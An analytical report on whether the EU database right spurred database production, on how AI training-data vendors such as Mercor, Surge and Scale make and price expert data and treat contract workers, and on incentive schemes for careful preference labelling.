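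The owners who sued in the early years were often those who least needed the incentive because, like the Horseracing Board, they would have needed their lists even without the right. Maurer found that companies with telephone listings, sports fixtures, concert times or broadcast schedules made up fewer than 5% of database companies but brought at least half of the lawsuits.

### What the directory misses

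An entry in the directory could be a small list of suppliers or a legal database that an entire profession uses. A publisher that merges ten databases into one online service removes nine entries, even though its customers lose nothing. *A New Outlook on the Economic Dimension of the Database Protection Debate* (Bitton, 2005) cites figures showing that the number of databases in the directory rose by 35% between 1991 and 1997, from 7,637 to 10,338, while the number of files in them rose from 4 billion to 11.2 billion. The average database roughly doubled in size, which a count of entries would not show.

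The directory's narrow coverage is less of a problem. It lists mainly the products of publishers and other information businesses, and leaves out most of the data that companies now collect for their own use. The Commission argues that this coverage is close to what the right protects, since the 2004 rulings excluded most databases that are by-products of another activity. But the directory is still an imperfect measure, because lawmakers wanted more investment and it records neither spending nor sales.

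The internet boom also complicates the comparison. European entries peaked in 2001, when the boom was ending, and some databases probably disappeared along with the companies that ran them. The crash hit American companies too, so it would explain the falling ratio of European to American entries only if European database firms were more exposed, or if American firms used the internet to win customers from them. The Gale figures can't separate these possibilities from an effect of the law.

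The United States is also an imperfect control group because, like every other country, it differed from Europe in more than the new right. In 1991 its Supreme Court ended copyright protection based on labour alone, so American database makers were adjusting to a legal change while Europe prepared its directive. They could also sell in English to a large home market, and European makers could sell there too.

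Another defence of the right is that the European court narrowed it before database makers had much time to respond. National laws took effect between 1998 and 2001, and the court ruled in November 2004. This argument is somewhat convincing for sports bodies and others who create their own data, but much less so for publishers who gather data from outside sources, because they kept their protection. These publishers had nine more years to respond before the 2013 count, and their databases are the ones that the directory mainly lists and that lawmakers most wanted to encourage.

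The law also protects databases that would probably have been made without it. Fisher and colleagues describe the requirement of substantial investment as a way to limit protection to databases that nobody would produce otherwise. But some courts have required little investment. Germany's Federal Court of Justice accepted €4,000. The maker of such a database can recover that cost with a few sales before anyone copies it, so protection is unlikely to change the decision to make it.

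The right could even reduce production, because database makers often use other people's databases. Bitton argues that a strong right forces later makers to buy a licence or collect the same facts again. In the 2017 consultation, 67.3% of private owners said they also used private databases. If a firm plans to combine three existing registers into a new product, the right raises its expected revenue but may also raise the price of the registers. The right discourages the product if it adds more to the firm's costs than to its expected revenue.

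The figures cannot rule out a small benefit. European entries rose and then fell by almost a thousand in six years. If the right had added 5%, or about 150 databases, nobody could have distinguished that increase from swings of that size. A very large and lasting benefit is much harder to reconcile with the evidence. If the right had doubled European production, Europe would have had only about 2,300 databases in 2013 without it, or one for every six in the United States. There would have to be some other reason for Europe to fall so far behind.

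### What a better study would need

Economists often study a new law by comparing the change among people it affected with the change among people it did not. They call this a difference-in-differences study, and its basic calculation is a subtraction:

effect of the right = growth where makers gained the right − growth where they did not

As an invented example, suppose that between 1995 and 2000 the number of company directories grew by 50% in France and 30% in the United States. By the simple estimate, the right added 20 percentage points to French growth. But suppose the number also grew by 45% in Britain, where directories already had protection. France is then only 5 points ahead of a country where the law changed much less, and most of the apparent effect seems to reflect growth across Europe.

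The calculation is valid only if French and American directories would have grown at the same rate without the right. Nobody can observe that directly, but researchers can check whether the two grew at similar rates for several years before the right took effect. The ratios for 2002, 2004 and 2013 can't be used for this check because all three are from later years. A study would need figures for individual databases from the early 1990s onwards, preferably including what makers spent, what customers paid and how many people used each product.

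Member states brought in the right at different times, so a researcher could check whether database production rose in each country after its own law took effect. If the right increased production, the rise should be larger in countries with weak earlier protection than in Britain and Ireland, where protection was already stronger. But there were only fifteen member states at the time, so an unrelated event in one or two large countries could sway the result.

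The 2004 rulings allow a second test, because many makers who create their own data lost protection. A researcher could compare makers who create data with those who collect it from others, before and after the rulings. The Commission points out that football leagues and racing bodies still produce their lists, but selling data is not their only business. A harder test would be a company that only sells data it pays people to create.

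Researchers would also have to track which firms could claim the right. Otherwise, the control group would include American companies that had set up European subsidiaries to obtain it, and the effect would look smaller than it was.

The official studies did not establish whether the right led to more databases. The European Commission's *Study to Support an Impact Assessment* (2022) reported that there was still "little tangible evidence" for judging possible changes to the directive. It relied mainly on earlier research and on opinions from surveys and interviews. It also found that contracts usually override the right in practice, as experts had told the Commission's contractor four years earlier.

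### Why the right survived

In 2001 the Dutch law professor Bernt Hugenholtz joined Maurer and Onsrud in arguing that the EU should admit the right was unnecessary and abolish it. They doubted this was politically possible, so they also proposed ways to limit the damage, such as refusing protection where the owner would have made the investment anyway for another business, or enforcing the right only where copying threatened a database's existence. The European court later moved towards both proposals, the first with its 2004 rulings on created data and the second with its 2021 test of harm to investment.

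In a *Financial Times* column of January 2006, "Two database cheers for the EU" (listed in EDRi's *Evaluation of EU rules on databases*), the legal scholar James Boyle welcomed the Commission's first evaluation and its decision to look at the numbers. According to the column, as quoted in Open Rights Group's *Database Directive*, the Commission had used a method similar to one Boyle had described in an earlier column.

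Mark Davison, another legal scholar, was harsher. In a passage that Onsrud quotes, he argues that Europe took on all the costs of a new property right and, on the evidence, gained nothing from it. He thought the directive was a mistake, but one that was almost impossible to undo. "Gained nothing" is stronger than the directory figures allow, but the verdict also depends on who bears the burden of proof. Bitton quotes the economist Paul David, who argued that people who want stronger rights should have to show that the existing ones have done no economic harm. By that standard, the lack of a proven benefit counts against the right.

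In submissions to the 2005 evaluation, publishers called the database right crucial to their continued success. Most respondents to a restricted industry survey said that it had increased legal certainty, reduced the cost of protecting databases and created business opportunities. Commercial publishers told Fisher and colleagues that they preferred one European right to the patchwork of protections they had to use elsewhere.

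These benefits are plausible, but they do not show that the right led to more databases. A publisher can get all of them from a database it would have made anyway, so it has good reason to support the right in every consultation. Bitton notes that the American campaign for a similar right relied on economists paid by an industry association. Their argument may still be right, but the payment is a reason to look for evidence from people with less to gain.

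The 2005 evaluation offered four options: repeal the whole directive, withdraw only the database right, amend the directive, or leave it unchanged. It predicted that the industry would resist either form of repeal considerably. According to Pinsent Masons' *Should Europe repeal its database law*, the responsible commissioner, Charlie McCreevy, wanted EU rules to encourage the database sector and asked for more views. The right stayed in force.

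In 2018 the evidence of benefits was still limited, and Fisher and colleagues advised the Commission not to overlook abolition, which they suggested might leave the law no more uncertain than it already was. They also proposed keeping the right but targeting it better. Makers would have to register a database to claim protection, which would last five years and be renewable. Users would have access to deposited copies of old databases that had been public. Registration would at least have separated makers who wanted the right from those who received it automatically, and it would have produced the official count that researchers lacked.

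The Commission decided that even limited reform would be disproportionate to the problems. It had found no sign that the right was blocking access to important data or seriously restricting competition, largely because the 2004 rulings had kept its scope narrow. In the contractor's survey, 48% of users reported no additional costs from the right and none reported high ones. But in the public consultation, 63.5% of users with an opinion thought the costs outweighed the benefits, though users did not agree on a remedy. Of all respondents, 30.2% wanted to amend the right, 22.6% wanted no change and 27.4% favoured other solutions, which ranged from repeal to stronger protection.

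The Commission also valued having one set of rules across the EU, and so did most of the people it consulted. This is a good reason to keep the directive's common standard for copyright in databases, but a weaker one for keeping the separate database right. The 2005 evaluation had already recognised that governments could keep the copyright standard and abolish the database right. By 2022, the main options the Commission's consultants were assessing concerned whether the right should cover machine-generated data.

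## Mercor, Surge and Scale: alignment data made to order

The companies that sell human-made training data to AI laboratories grew large without a database right. Scale AI was founded in 2016 and became known for labelling images and text. Surge AI, founded in 2020, specialises in skilled judgements of what models write. Mercor began in 2023 as a recruitment platform and changed its business when AI developers kept asking it for experts. All three are American and work largely to order, so a laboratory agrees to pay before the data exists.

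A right against copying therefore adds little to such a deal, and the European one would not fit these vendors well anyway, because they are American and mostly create data rather than obtain it. Paying a lawyer to write a new answer, for example, is clearly creating data.

### From order to delivery

A laboratory that wants its model to give better advice to tenants, for example, tells the vendor which field to cover, what each record should contain and how hard the tasks should be. Some laboratories pay only for "stumpers", the workers' name for tasks that the laboratory's current model fails. Dzieza, a journalist, describes such orders in a report for The Verge and New York Magazine that draws on interviews with more than 30 workers. 科技迷M (2026) republished the report in Chinese as *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己*.

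The vendor then recruits workers. At Mercor, every candidate has a 20-minute video interview with an AI program about their CV and field. Contrary Research, which profiles technology companies, reports that candidates can retake the interview up to three times and that some jobs also require a written exercise. Mercor's staff review the results, according to Fortune (2026). Successful candidates sign a contract, agree to a background check and install monitoring software. Surge tests applicants on samples of the work and later hides quizzes among their tasks.

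On one Mercor project, several hundred people wrote questions that a user might ask a chatbot. For each question they wrote an ideal answer and then a rubric, a detailed list of criteria for marking other answers. Each task took hours. Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026) compares writing a rubric to designing the bar exam for lawyers. Workers on other projects mark the rubrics, use them to grade chatbots, or write out the reasoning behind an ideal answer step by step. Reviewers check the work before it goes to the laboratory.

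The workers rarely know which laboratory that is. Managers call it "the client" and refer to each project by a code name. One Mercor agreement allows workers to say only that they provide expertise in some field to help a leading AI lab improve its models. Dzieza found workers disguising even the code names in public forums, where a project called Raven became "Poe". This secrecy protects the laboratory's lead time, since a competitor can't order the same data without knowing what it bought.

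硅星人Pro's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), a Chinese report on the industry, explains how vendors set prices. They start from what an expert would normally earn for similar work and how many hours it will take, then add the cost of organising the work, writing the rubrics, building any software and correcting errors. Laboratories pay by the task or by the project.

Some datasets go to a single laboratory, which helps to design them. Mercor's vice-president Chirag Mahapatra told 硅星人Pro that vendors can deliver other datasets to several buyers by agreement and so spread the cost. Surge also sells ready-made datasets. A vendor that makes data before finding all its buyers faces some risk of copying, but its buyers are few, all sign contracts, and a laboratory has little reason to give its rivals data it paid for.

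A vendor can rarely sell the same data to the same laboratory twice, and the laboratory may reword the records it has bought, turning 100,000 of them into 300,000. A vendor that has finished the data on one branch of law has to move on to another to win the next order. Fifteen years of legal protection for existing records would be worth little to a business that depends on making new ones.

### From labels to simulated offices

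Mahapatra remembers when the work consisted of sorting spam and marking stop signs in photographs for self-driving cars, which any careful person could do. Later, workers compared model answers, and then people with doctorates wrote rubrics. The work changed partly because of how models learned to code. A computer can run a program to see whether it works, so models learned by trial and error. No such test exists for a financial analysis or an advertisement. According to Dzieza, AI companies have spent billions of dollars to have professionals define good work precisely enough to create one. A rubric can have 40 or 50 criteria, and occasionally more than a hundred.

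Laboratories now also order reinforcement-learning environments, simulated workplaces where a model attempts a task and receives an automatic score. The vendor delivers the task, a working imitation of the software the task requires, and a verifier, the program or set of criteria that produces the score.

硅星人Pro gives the example of a model acting as an assistant to a boss who says only that he would like to see someone in Shanghai next week. The model has to search simulated chats and emails to work out who he means, check the calendar for clashes and book the trip. If it sends an email, the simulated mailbox has to change as a real one would, and the simulation has to be reset before the next attempt. A program can check that the email reached the right person with its attachment, but an expert has to write the criteria for judging whether the itinerary is sensible.

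People therefore still produce much of the material. Mercor has teams of lawyers, bankers or consultants act out office work and write a hundred or more emails, slides, forecasts and other documents about one project, such as an imaginary mining company's plan to move into data centres. A second team uses these documents to write tasks that the model fails.

Environments have become a large part of the business. Contrary Research reports that Anthropic's leaders have discussed spending more than $1 billion on them in one year, and that Surge was marketing them as its biggest product by August 2026. In July, Mercor bought Deeptune, a startup that had recreated hundreds of business applications for AI agents to practise on. An environment may stay useful longer than a set of preferences, because developers can train each new model in it until the tasks become too easy.

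### Revenue and pay

The Information, which saw Mercor's financial documents, reports gross revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than in all of 2025. Gross revenue is everything customers pay, including what Mercor passes on to its workers. 茄子 (2026) summarises the same documents in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* and puts the workers' share at about two thirds, which would be roughly $410 million in six months. Mercor's gross margin was about 27% in 2025 and rose to 33% by the second quarter of 2026.

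Investors expect much more growth. In November 2026 Mercor's chief executive announced a $750 million funding round that valued the company at $20 billion (Foody, 2026, *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*). Some of the money went to employees who sold their shares, and Riley (2026) notes in *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation* that the company has not said how much.

Surge's last published revenue figure is $1.2 billion for 2024. Scale's revenue was just under $1 billion in 2025, up from $870 million the year before, according to Forbes' *Inside Scale AI’s Business After Meta’s Bombshell $14 Billion Deal* (2026). That total includes software for companies and governments as well as data. Handshake, a job site for students and graduates, entered the market in 2025. The Information reports that its revenue from AI training has since reached an annual rate of nearly $1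 billion.

An annual rate multiplies a recent month's revenue by twelve, which makes a fast-growing company look larger. Foody put Mercor's at over $2 billion in June 2026, but doubling its revenue for the first half of the year gives $1.2 billion. Even using the lower figure, these four companies' combined revenue exceeds some estimates of their entire market, such as the $2.6 billion for 2026 that Contrary Research cites.

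Pay varies widely by profession. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports the rates recruiters advertised in October 2026, and Fortune lists some of Mercor's January rates. Conversations with Tyler's *Brendan Foody on Teaching AI and the Future of Knowledge Work* gives a rate for poets.

| Work | Dollars an hour | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Civil rights law | up to 400 | PYMNTS |
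| Condensed matter physics | 170 | PYMNTS |
| Finance (Mercor) | up to 150 | Fortune |
| Poetry (Mercor) | 150 | Conversations with Tyler |
| Engineering, law, medicine or finance (Surge) | 75 to 150 | Contrary Research |
| Software engineering | up to 120 | PYMNTS |
| General work (Surge) | 25 to 50 | Contrary Research |
| Bilingual work (Mercor) | from 10 | Fortune |

Few people earn these rates full-time. Mercor advertises an average of $86 an hour, and says it pays about $2 million a day and has around 30,000 professionals working on its platform each week. If these figures are right, the average worker puts in between five and six hours a week and earns less than $500. Many may want only part-time work, but others ask for more and can't get it.

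### What the money buys

The documents that The Information saw divide Mercor's revenue by type of customer but not by the purpose of the data. The published totals for Surge, Scale and Handshake don't separate out alignment data either, so there is no sound basis for estimating its share.

Defining that share would be difficult even with full access to the accounts. Any expert demonstration is alignment data in the broad sense, so most of Mercor's output would count. A more useful definition would cover only data that makes models safe and honest rather than more capable, but a single record can do both. Suppose a banker writes a rubric with ten criteria for a financial memo. Nine check the figures and the layout, and the tenth requires a warning that the forecast is uncertain. An accountant would have no sensible way to divide the banker's fee between safety and capability.

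Most of the buyers' money appears to go on capability. Foody writes that "labs want models that do economically valuable work". For GDPval, its test of professional skills, OpenAI chose 44 occupations from the nine industries that contribute most to American GDP. Palazzolo reports in *How Anthropic and OpenAI Are Developing AI ‘Co-Workers’* that laboratories are teaching models to use office software such as Salesforce and Zendesk. *How AI labs use Mercor to get the data companies won’t share* reports that when firms refuse to hand over records that would help to automate their own business, laboratories hire the firms' former employees, who know how the work is done.

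Vendors do sell alignment data in the narrower sense. Surge's annotators try to get models to break their safety rules, then advise on fixes. Instructions for its workers that became public in 2025 covered how chatbots should handle medical advice, violence and hate speech. On one Mercor project, workers judged whether a chatbot followed instructions and used a suitable tone.

If 5% of Mercor's revenue came from safety data, that would be about $31 million in six months, roughly the cost of ten datasets like the invented scam red-teaming records. Laboratories could afford the missing data, but they have little reason to buy some kinds of it.

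### What these buyers have reason to underfund

A letting agency might pay for a chatbot to write to its tenants. Preference data from letting agents would reward letters that bring the rent in quickly. Tenants might prefer letters that explain how to dispute a charge, but the agency is the customer, so neither it nor the laboratory has much reason to pay for tenants' opinions.

Laboratories do pay for views from outside their home market. Surge works in more than 70 languages, and workers on one Mercor project graded conversations in which Malaysian and Vietnamese users seemed to be practising English. But these people use chatbots and may one day pay for them. The gap is widest for people affected by a model they never use.

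Buyers have more mixed incentives to pay for findings that could embarrass them. A laboratory has good reason to look for failures it can fix before release, and its confidentiality contracts keep them out of the news. It has much less reason to look for failures that would be expensive to fix. Suppose it suspects that its companion chatbot keeps lonely people up at night. A careful study would cost money, and if it confirmed the suspicion, the laboratory would have to either change the chatbot and lose some of that use, or leave it unchanged and hold written proof that it knew about the problem. It may be cheaper not to commission the study. This is an inference from incentives, not a documented case.

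A laboratory that finds a failure has good reason to fix it but usually loses by publishing it, even though other developers' models might have the same flaw. Vendors make up for some of this secrecy. Scale AI (2026) reports that its safety laboratory published more than 450 evaluations of over 50 models in 2025. Surge maintains eight public benchmarks. But vendors profit most from publicising failures that laboratories will pay to correct. Contrary Research points out that the maker of a benchmark is the natural supplier of training data to improve scores on it. Surge's benchmarks mostly measure professional skills such as reading charts, following long instructions and doing mathematics.

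Outside auditors need test data that the laboratory has never seen. The laboratory can't order this data from a vendor in the usual way, because the vendor would deliver the questions and answers to the laboratory. It could pay an independent body to commission the test, as companies pay for financial audits, but a laboratory that volunteers for a tougher test than its rivals face mainly risks a worse result.

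An auditor with its own budget would bid against the laboratories for the same experts. A thousand hours of lawyers' time at $400 an hour would cost $400,000 in pay, or $600,000 in total if the vendor keeps a third of the price. A vendor that earns 90% of its revenue from laboratories might also hesitate to help an auditor embarrass them.

Selling one dataset to several laboratories would spread the cost and so fill some of these gaps. Safety data suits this arrangement better than most other data, because it gives a laboratory less of an advantage over its rivals. But shared sales would not pay for data like the scam records, which cost more to make than they are worth to all their buyers combined.

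### A few large buyers

About 91% of Mercor's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from developers of AI models, with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind among its top customers. Surge depends on much the same companies. Meta accounted for $150 million of Surge's revenue in 2024, an eighth of the total. These customers buy from several vendors at once and can switch easily. OpenAI dropped Surge in 2025 but kept buying from Mercor. Cohere, a smaller developer, moved its annotation in-house in 2023.

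In the model by Dai and colleagues, a single powerful buyer pays creators too little. The vendors show no obvious sign of being underpaid in this way. Mercor's margin has risen, and Contrary Research reports that Surge charges 1.5 to 10 times what its competitors charge. The vendors presumably benefit because laboratories are in a hurry and compete with one another for the best experts.

Having so few buyers may affect what vendors make more than what they charge. If half a dozen laboratories have no use for a kind of data, a vendor has almost no one else to sell it to. Mercor has told investors that startups and large companies will bring in more revenue than the laboratories by 2028. That would give vendors more buyers, but a bank that tests its own AI agents will also pay mainly for what helps the bank.

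Scale's experience shows how quickly these buyers can change suppliers. In June 2025 Meta, which develops its own models, paid $14.3 billion for 49% of the company, without voting rights, and hired its founder, Alexandr Wang, to lead its AI work. Scale's other customers had been giving it unreleased model outputs, safety data, rubrics and plans, as Sacra's *Meta stake triggers Scale client exodus* explains, and now a competitor owned nearly half of it. Google, which had planned to spend about $200 million with Scale that year, pulled back.

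Contrary Research reports that OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and xAI all ended their contracts with Scale, but accounts conflict. OpenAI said it had already been winding down its work with Scale for six to twelve months, according to AllMind's *Scale AI not 'winding down' following Meta deal*, whereas Sacra dates the withdrawal to just after the Meta deal. That autumn, Scale's finance chief said the company still worked with "all the major AI labs and tech companies" but would not name them, Newsio (2025) reported. Faisal (2026), in *Meta-Backed Scale AI Cuts Dozens of Frontier Data Jobs in Fresh Restructuring*, again lists OpenAI and Google among the labs Scale serves. Some customers may have kept smaller contracts or come back.

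Competitors gained quickly. Mercor's annualized revenue rose from $100 million in March 2025 to more than $450 million in September, and SiliconANGLE (2025) suggests that some of this growth came from Scale's former customers. Scale cut about 14% of its workforce a month after the deal, but it reports that its data business grew in 2025, did best in the second half and is now profitable.

Scale has since moved towards building AI applications for companies and governments. Dina (2026), in *Scale AI names ex-Google Cloud COO Francis deSouza as CEO*, reported in July that this business was on track to overtake Scale's data business within 18 months. In December Scale dismissed dozens of people from the team that serves AI laboratories, though it said it was still investing in that work.

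The customers who left Scale had contracts with it but evidently did not think the contracts were enough. A database right would have done little to reassure them, because a competitor can learn a laboratory's plans from its orders without copying any data. The supply of data recovered within months, partly because the experts work from home on their own computers and can sign up with another vendor.

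### Sudden cancellations and contractor status

The same flexibility makes the work precarious. Katya, a former content marketer who appears under a pseudonym in Dzieza's report, had worked on a Mercor project for two days when it stopped, and a few days later a supervisor announced that it was over. She had counted on the pay to rent a flat. A later project required harder work in the same time, for $8 an hour less.

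In an account featured by Longreads, a screenwriter named Fowler describes being hired for and dropped from seven projects on four platforms between February and April 2026. Mercor replied that it tries to give workers "as much notice as possible when these projects change", and other companies responded similarly. Mercor has also defended a pay cut connected with Musen, a project of about 5,000 people. According to AI Productivity, Mercor said the new work offered "steadier task volumes" and a higher limit on weekly hours.

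Demand is uncertain even for data made to order. When a laboratory stops ordering, the vendor stops paying its contractors, so the contractors bear most of the risk.

Workers also object to the monitoring. Mercor's software, Insightful, records their activity to the second, and Mercor may deduct time that the software classes as unproductive. The companies say they need such software to record hours accurately and to stop workers from using AI, which would defeat the purpose of buying human judgement.

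Tight deadlines can encourage the cheating that the software is meant to prevent. One retail expert's time limit for each task fell from eight hours to five and then to three and a half. She switched off the tracker, asked ChatGPT and Copilot how to write a question they could not answer, and had another chatbot make the result sound human. A laboratory that pushes for faster work may therefore get data written partly by the kind of model it is trying to improve. Other workers turn off the timer and finish the task unpaid.

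The vendors treat these workers as independent contractors, so they do not pay for payroll taxes, paid leave or health insurance. A class action in San Francisco accuses Surge of misclassifying employees and claims millions of dollars in unpaid wages. Surge calls the case "without merit" and was still contesting it in August 2026, according to Contrary Research. Moneywise reports similar accusations elsewhere in AI training work, and notes that a company is not supposed to tell an independent contractor when or how to work. Close monitoring and fixed times for each task make it harder to argue that the workers are independent. In the vendors' favour, workers can turn projects down and work for several platforms at once.

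If the courts sided with the workers, data would probably become more expensive. Suppose employee status raised Mercor's labour costs by 15%. Mercor spends about two thirds of its revenue on pay, so it would have to raise prices by around 10% or let its margin fall from 33% to 23%. Laboratories would probably pay more for data that improves a profitable product, and cut back first on data that was barely worth buying at the old price.

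## Preference labelling: paying for quality that is hard to check

A laboratory that buys preference data receives a list of choices. It can't see whether the rater who made each choice read both answers, only compared their lengths, or clicked at random. If the laboratory pays the same for careful and careless labels, a rater who hurries earns more per hour than one who reads. Economists call this problem moral hazard, in which one side pays for effort that only the other side can observe. A right against copying would not help, because it would protect careful and careless labels equally.

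Someone who hires a roofer also faces moral hazard, but a leak will reveal bad work. A laboratory mixes the work of many raters, often with AI-written data, before it trains a model, so it can't trace a disappointing result to one rater. It also can't assume that an odd choice was careless, because careful people often disagree.

### How often raters agree

OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The contractors who labelled its training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. A separate group who had not taken the contractors' screening test agreed 77.3% of the time. Newer papers report similar agreement, with nearly 80% on 300 comparisons in *TaP* (2025) and 78.1% in *PrivacyAlign* (2026), a dataset about how AI agents handle personal information. The tasks differ too much to show a trend,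 but even good raters are well short of unanimity, and two people choosing at random between two answers would already agree half the time.

Some of the disagreement is about taste. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) examined pairs on which raters split and found that they often wanted different lengths or layouts. They also disagreed about whether a model should refuse a request and which of two refusals was better. Other disagreements come from oversights. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), researchers comparing summaries agreed 73% of the time, but about 95% in cases they had discussed. Discussion can correct mistakes, though it can also lead people to defer to a confident colleague.

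A buyer can instead pay more raters to judge each pair. In the same project, taking the majority choice of three raters increased agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. At 50 cents a judgement, using three raters rather than one would raise the cost of labelling 100,000 pairs from $50,000 to $150,000.

Raw agreement can mislead when one label is rare. Raters for *PrivacyAlign* also marked whether an answer left out something it should have included, and agreed 75.8% of the time. They marked only 16.5% of answers this way, so two people ticking boxes at random at that rate would agree on about 72.4%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

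kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The agreement score is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It was only 0.12 for this label, compared with 0.61 for the preferences. *PrivacyAlign* argues that the low score mostly reflects how rare the label is, and that the majority's labels are better than the score suggests.

Buyers should be just as careful with very high figures. Wang and colleagues report a kappa of 0.89 for NVIDIA's preference data, weighted so that large disagreements count more than small ones. They calculated it after keeping only the three closest scores for each pair and dropping pairs on which even those three differed widely. If five people score a pair 3, 2, 2, −1 and −2, the rule keeps the first three, and the overall score of 2 ignores the two people who preferred the other answer. An earlier NVIDIA dataset,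 *HelpSteer2* (2024), started with a kappa of 0.47 for helpfulness and reached 0.71 after similar filtering and at least two human reviews of each label. Some of that gain probably came from better work and some from removing dissent, but the two figures don't show how much came from each.

Raters may also learn what a vendor expects. Wang and colleagues used two vendors and found that one vendor's raters gave noticeably stronger judgements. The researchers suggest that training could explain the difference, although the two groups also worked on different tasks. Outsiders can seldom investigate such effects. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites an analysis that found that developers of major models virtually stopped reporting who their annotators were or how they trained them after 2022.

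### A bonus for passing hidden tests

A company can reward careful rating by hiding golden questions, pairs for which it already knows the right answer, among the ordinary work. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) sets out a contract that pays every rater a base amount, plus a bonus to those who get enough golden questions right.

A golden question needs an answer that is clearly correct, because otherwise a mistake is weak evidence of carelessness. It also has to look like the ordinary pairs, or raters could recognise the tests and make an effort only on those. The company can find candidates by choosing the pairs on which a reward model is most confident, then asking experts to remove any doubtful ones.

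The same lead author worked out the mathematics in an earlier paper, Liu, Wang and colleagues' *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025). Let η be the share of pairs that a rater judges carefully, and assume that the rater flips a coin on the rest. The chance of passing any one check is

(1 + cη) / 2

where c, between 0 and 1, measures how reliably care leads to the expected answer. A rater who always guesses passes half the checks. If c is 0.9, a rater who is always careful passes 95%.

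Let B be the bonus and E what it costs the rater, in time and effort, to judge every pair carefully. Let P₁ be the chance of earning the bonus with full care and P₀ the chance with pure guessing. For a rater who considers only average earnings, care pays better than guessing if

B × (P₁ − P₀) > E

The base pay is not in the condition because the rater receives it either way. It affects only whether the job is worth taking.

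In an invented example, a rater labels 300 pairs a week, including 20 golden questions, and must get at least 18 of those 20 right to earn the bonus. Careful reading takes two minutes a pair, or ten hours a week. The rater values this time at $12 an hour, so E is $120. With c at 0.9, the rater has a 92.5% chance of earning the bonus with full care and about a 1 in 5,000 chance by guessing. The bonus therefore has to be more than about $130. The table assumes $150.

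| Pairs judged carefully | Chance of the bonus | Average bonus | Cost of care | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.02% | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| 50% | 5.8% | $9 | $60 | −$51 |
| 80% | 45.5% | $68 | $96 | −$28 |
| All | 92.5% | $139 | $120 | $19 |

Full care is the best choice. With a base of $30, the company pays a careful rater about $169 a week on average, or 56 cents a pair.

Even when the contract works, a careful rater misses the bonus through bad luck about one week in thirteen, and people who dislike that risk will want higher pay. If the company lowered the pass mark to 15, a careful rater would almost never miss it, but the rater would then do better by being careful on only 80% of pairs. That would save $24 of effort and reduce the chance of the bonus by just five percentage points, worth about $8. Both papers find more generally that, because raters adjust their effort to the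 pass mark, adding golden questions improves the contract more slowly than ordinary statistics would suggest.

Liu, Wang and colleagues show that paying in proportion to the share of checks passed improves faster as checks are added. In the example, the company would have to pay at least $13.33 for each golden question answered correctly to make careful work worthwhile. Someone who guessed every answer would then collect about $133, and the company could prevent this only with a negative base payment, in effect a fee for taking the job.

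Liu, Cai and colleagues also tried golden questions on 90 people recruited online. Each person judged which answer was safer in nine pairs, two of them tests, for a bonus worth half the base pay. For half the participants, the tests were realistic golden questions. For the others, the tests were the same pairs with an added instruction to choose a particular answer, a common check in surveys. In the first group, people who passed chose the expected answer on 92.2% of the other pairs, compared with 81.1% for those who failed. The gap was smaller in the second group, at 90.3% and 83.3%.

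The trial supports using tests that look like ordinary work. Everyone was offered the bonus, so the trial does not show that it made anyone more careful. The other pairs also had fairly clear answers, which made accuracy measurable but left out the hard cases. A rater could pass the tests by skimming, answering the obvious pairs correctly and guessing on the close ones, where the buyer most needs a careful opinion.

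### When there is no right answer

Suppose a pair splits careful people 60 to 40, and the company checks a rater's choice against an expert's. Liu, Wang and colleagues derive c for this kind of check. It is the average over all pairs of

4 × (p − ½) × (q − ½)

where p is the chance that a careful rater prefers answer 1 and q is the chance that the expert does. If both are 60%, c is only 0.04. A careful rater then matches the expert 52% of the time and a guesser 50%, so the company would need thousands of checks to tell them apart. If both are 95%, c is 0.81 and the careful rater matches the expert about 90% of the time.

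Many real pairs are close calls. On three of the four datasets that Liu, Wang and colleagues examined, a company would need roughly 100 to 500 checks per rater for a reasonably reliable verdict, even under optimistic assumptions. If a rater labels 1,000 pairs a week, an expert might have to redo a few hundred of them. The company could hire the expert to do the labelling instead, but it would then need a way to check the expert's work.

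One proposal is to show raters some pairs twice. Raters who disagree with an expert should still make the same choice both times. If careful raters repeat their choice 95% of the time and guessers 50%, c returns to 0.9, even on questions of taste. The company also doesn't have to pay an expert.

The method relies on careless raters choosing at random. But a rater who always picks the longer answer will be perfectly consistent without reading either one. Swapping the order of the answers would catch a rater who always clicks on the left, but not one who judges by length.

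### Scoring raters against one another

A company can also compare raters' choices without knowing the right answer. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser proposed such a method, called peer prediction, in 2005. In one simple form, two raters judge some of the same pairs and some different ones. Their score is how often they agree on the shared pairs minus how often their choices match on the different ones.

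The subtraction removes the reward for some lazy habits. Two people who always choose answer 1 agree on every shared pair and every unrelated pair, so they score 0, as do people who flip coins. Careful raters who agree on 78% of shared pairs and choose each position half the time score 0.28. The company can therefore pay for effort on pairs that have no answer key.

Peer prediction rewards agreement whether raters read carefully or took the same shortcut. If everyone picks the longer answer, they will agree on nearly every shared pair and score close to 0.5. The method also pays sincere raters less if their tastes are unusual. A tenant rating alongside letting agents would lose pay for preferring the letter that explains how to dispute a charge, even though the tenant's opinion may be the most useful in the dataset.

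Chatbots make the problem worse. *TaP* found that AI raters agreed with one another more than 90% of the time, so two people who secretly had chatbots do the work, even different ones, could score about 0.4 and earn more than two careful readers.

### Borrowed answers and faulty tasks

Some raters use chatbots. A retail expert writing questions for Mercor used ChatGPT and Copilot to meet a deadline. Odd phrasing might reveal that a chatbot wrote a question, but a preference is a single click, with no style to recognise. Wang and colleagues let their annotators search the internet but banned AI tools. They also required short justifications, which give a reviewer some text to check, though a chatbot can write those too.

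Vendors may be involved too. 硅星人Pro reports rumours from within the Chinese industry that some suppliers have experts put their names to synthetic data. None of this evidence shows how common the practice is, but suppliers have a clear incentive, since an expert's hour costs far more than a chatbot's reply.

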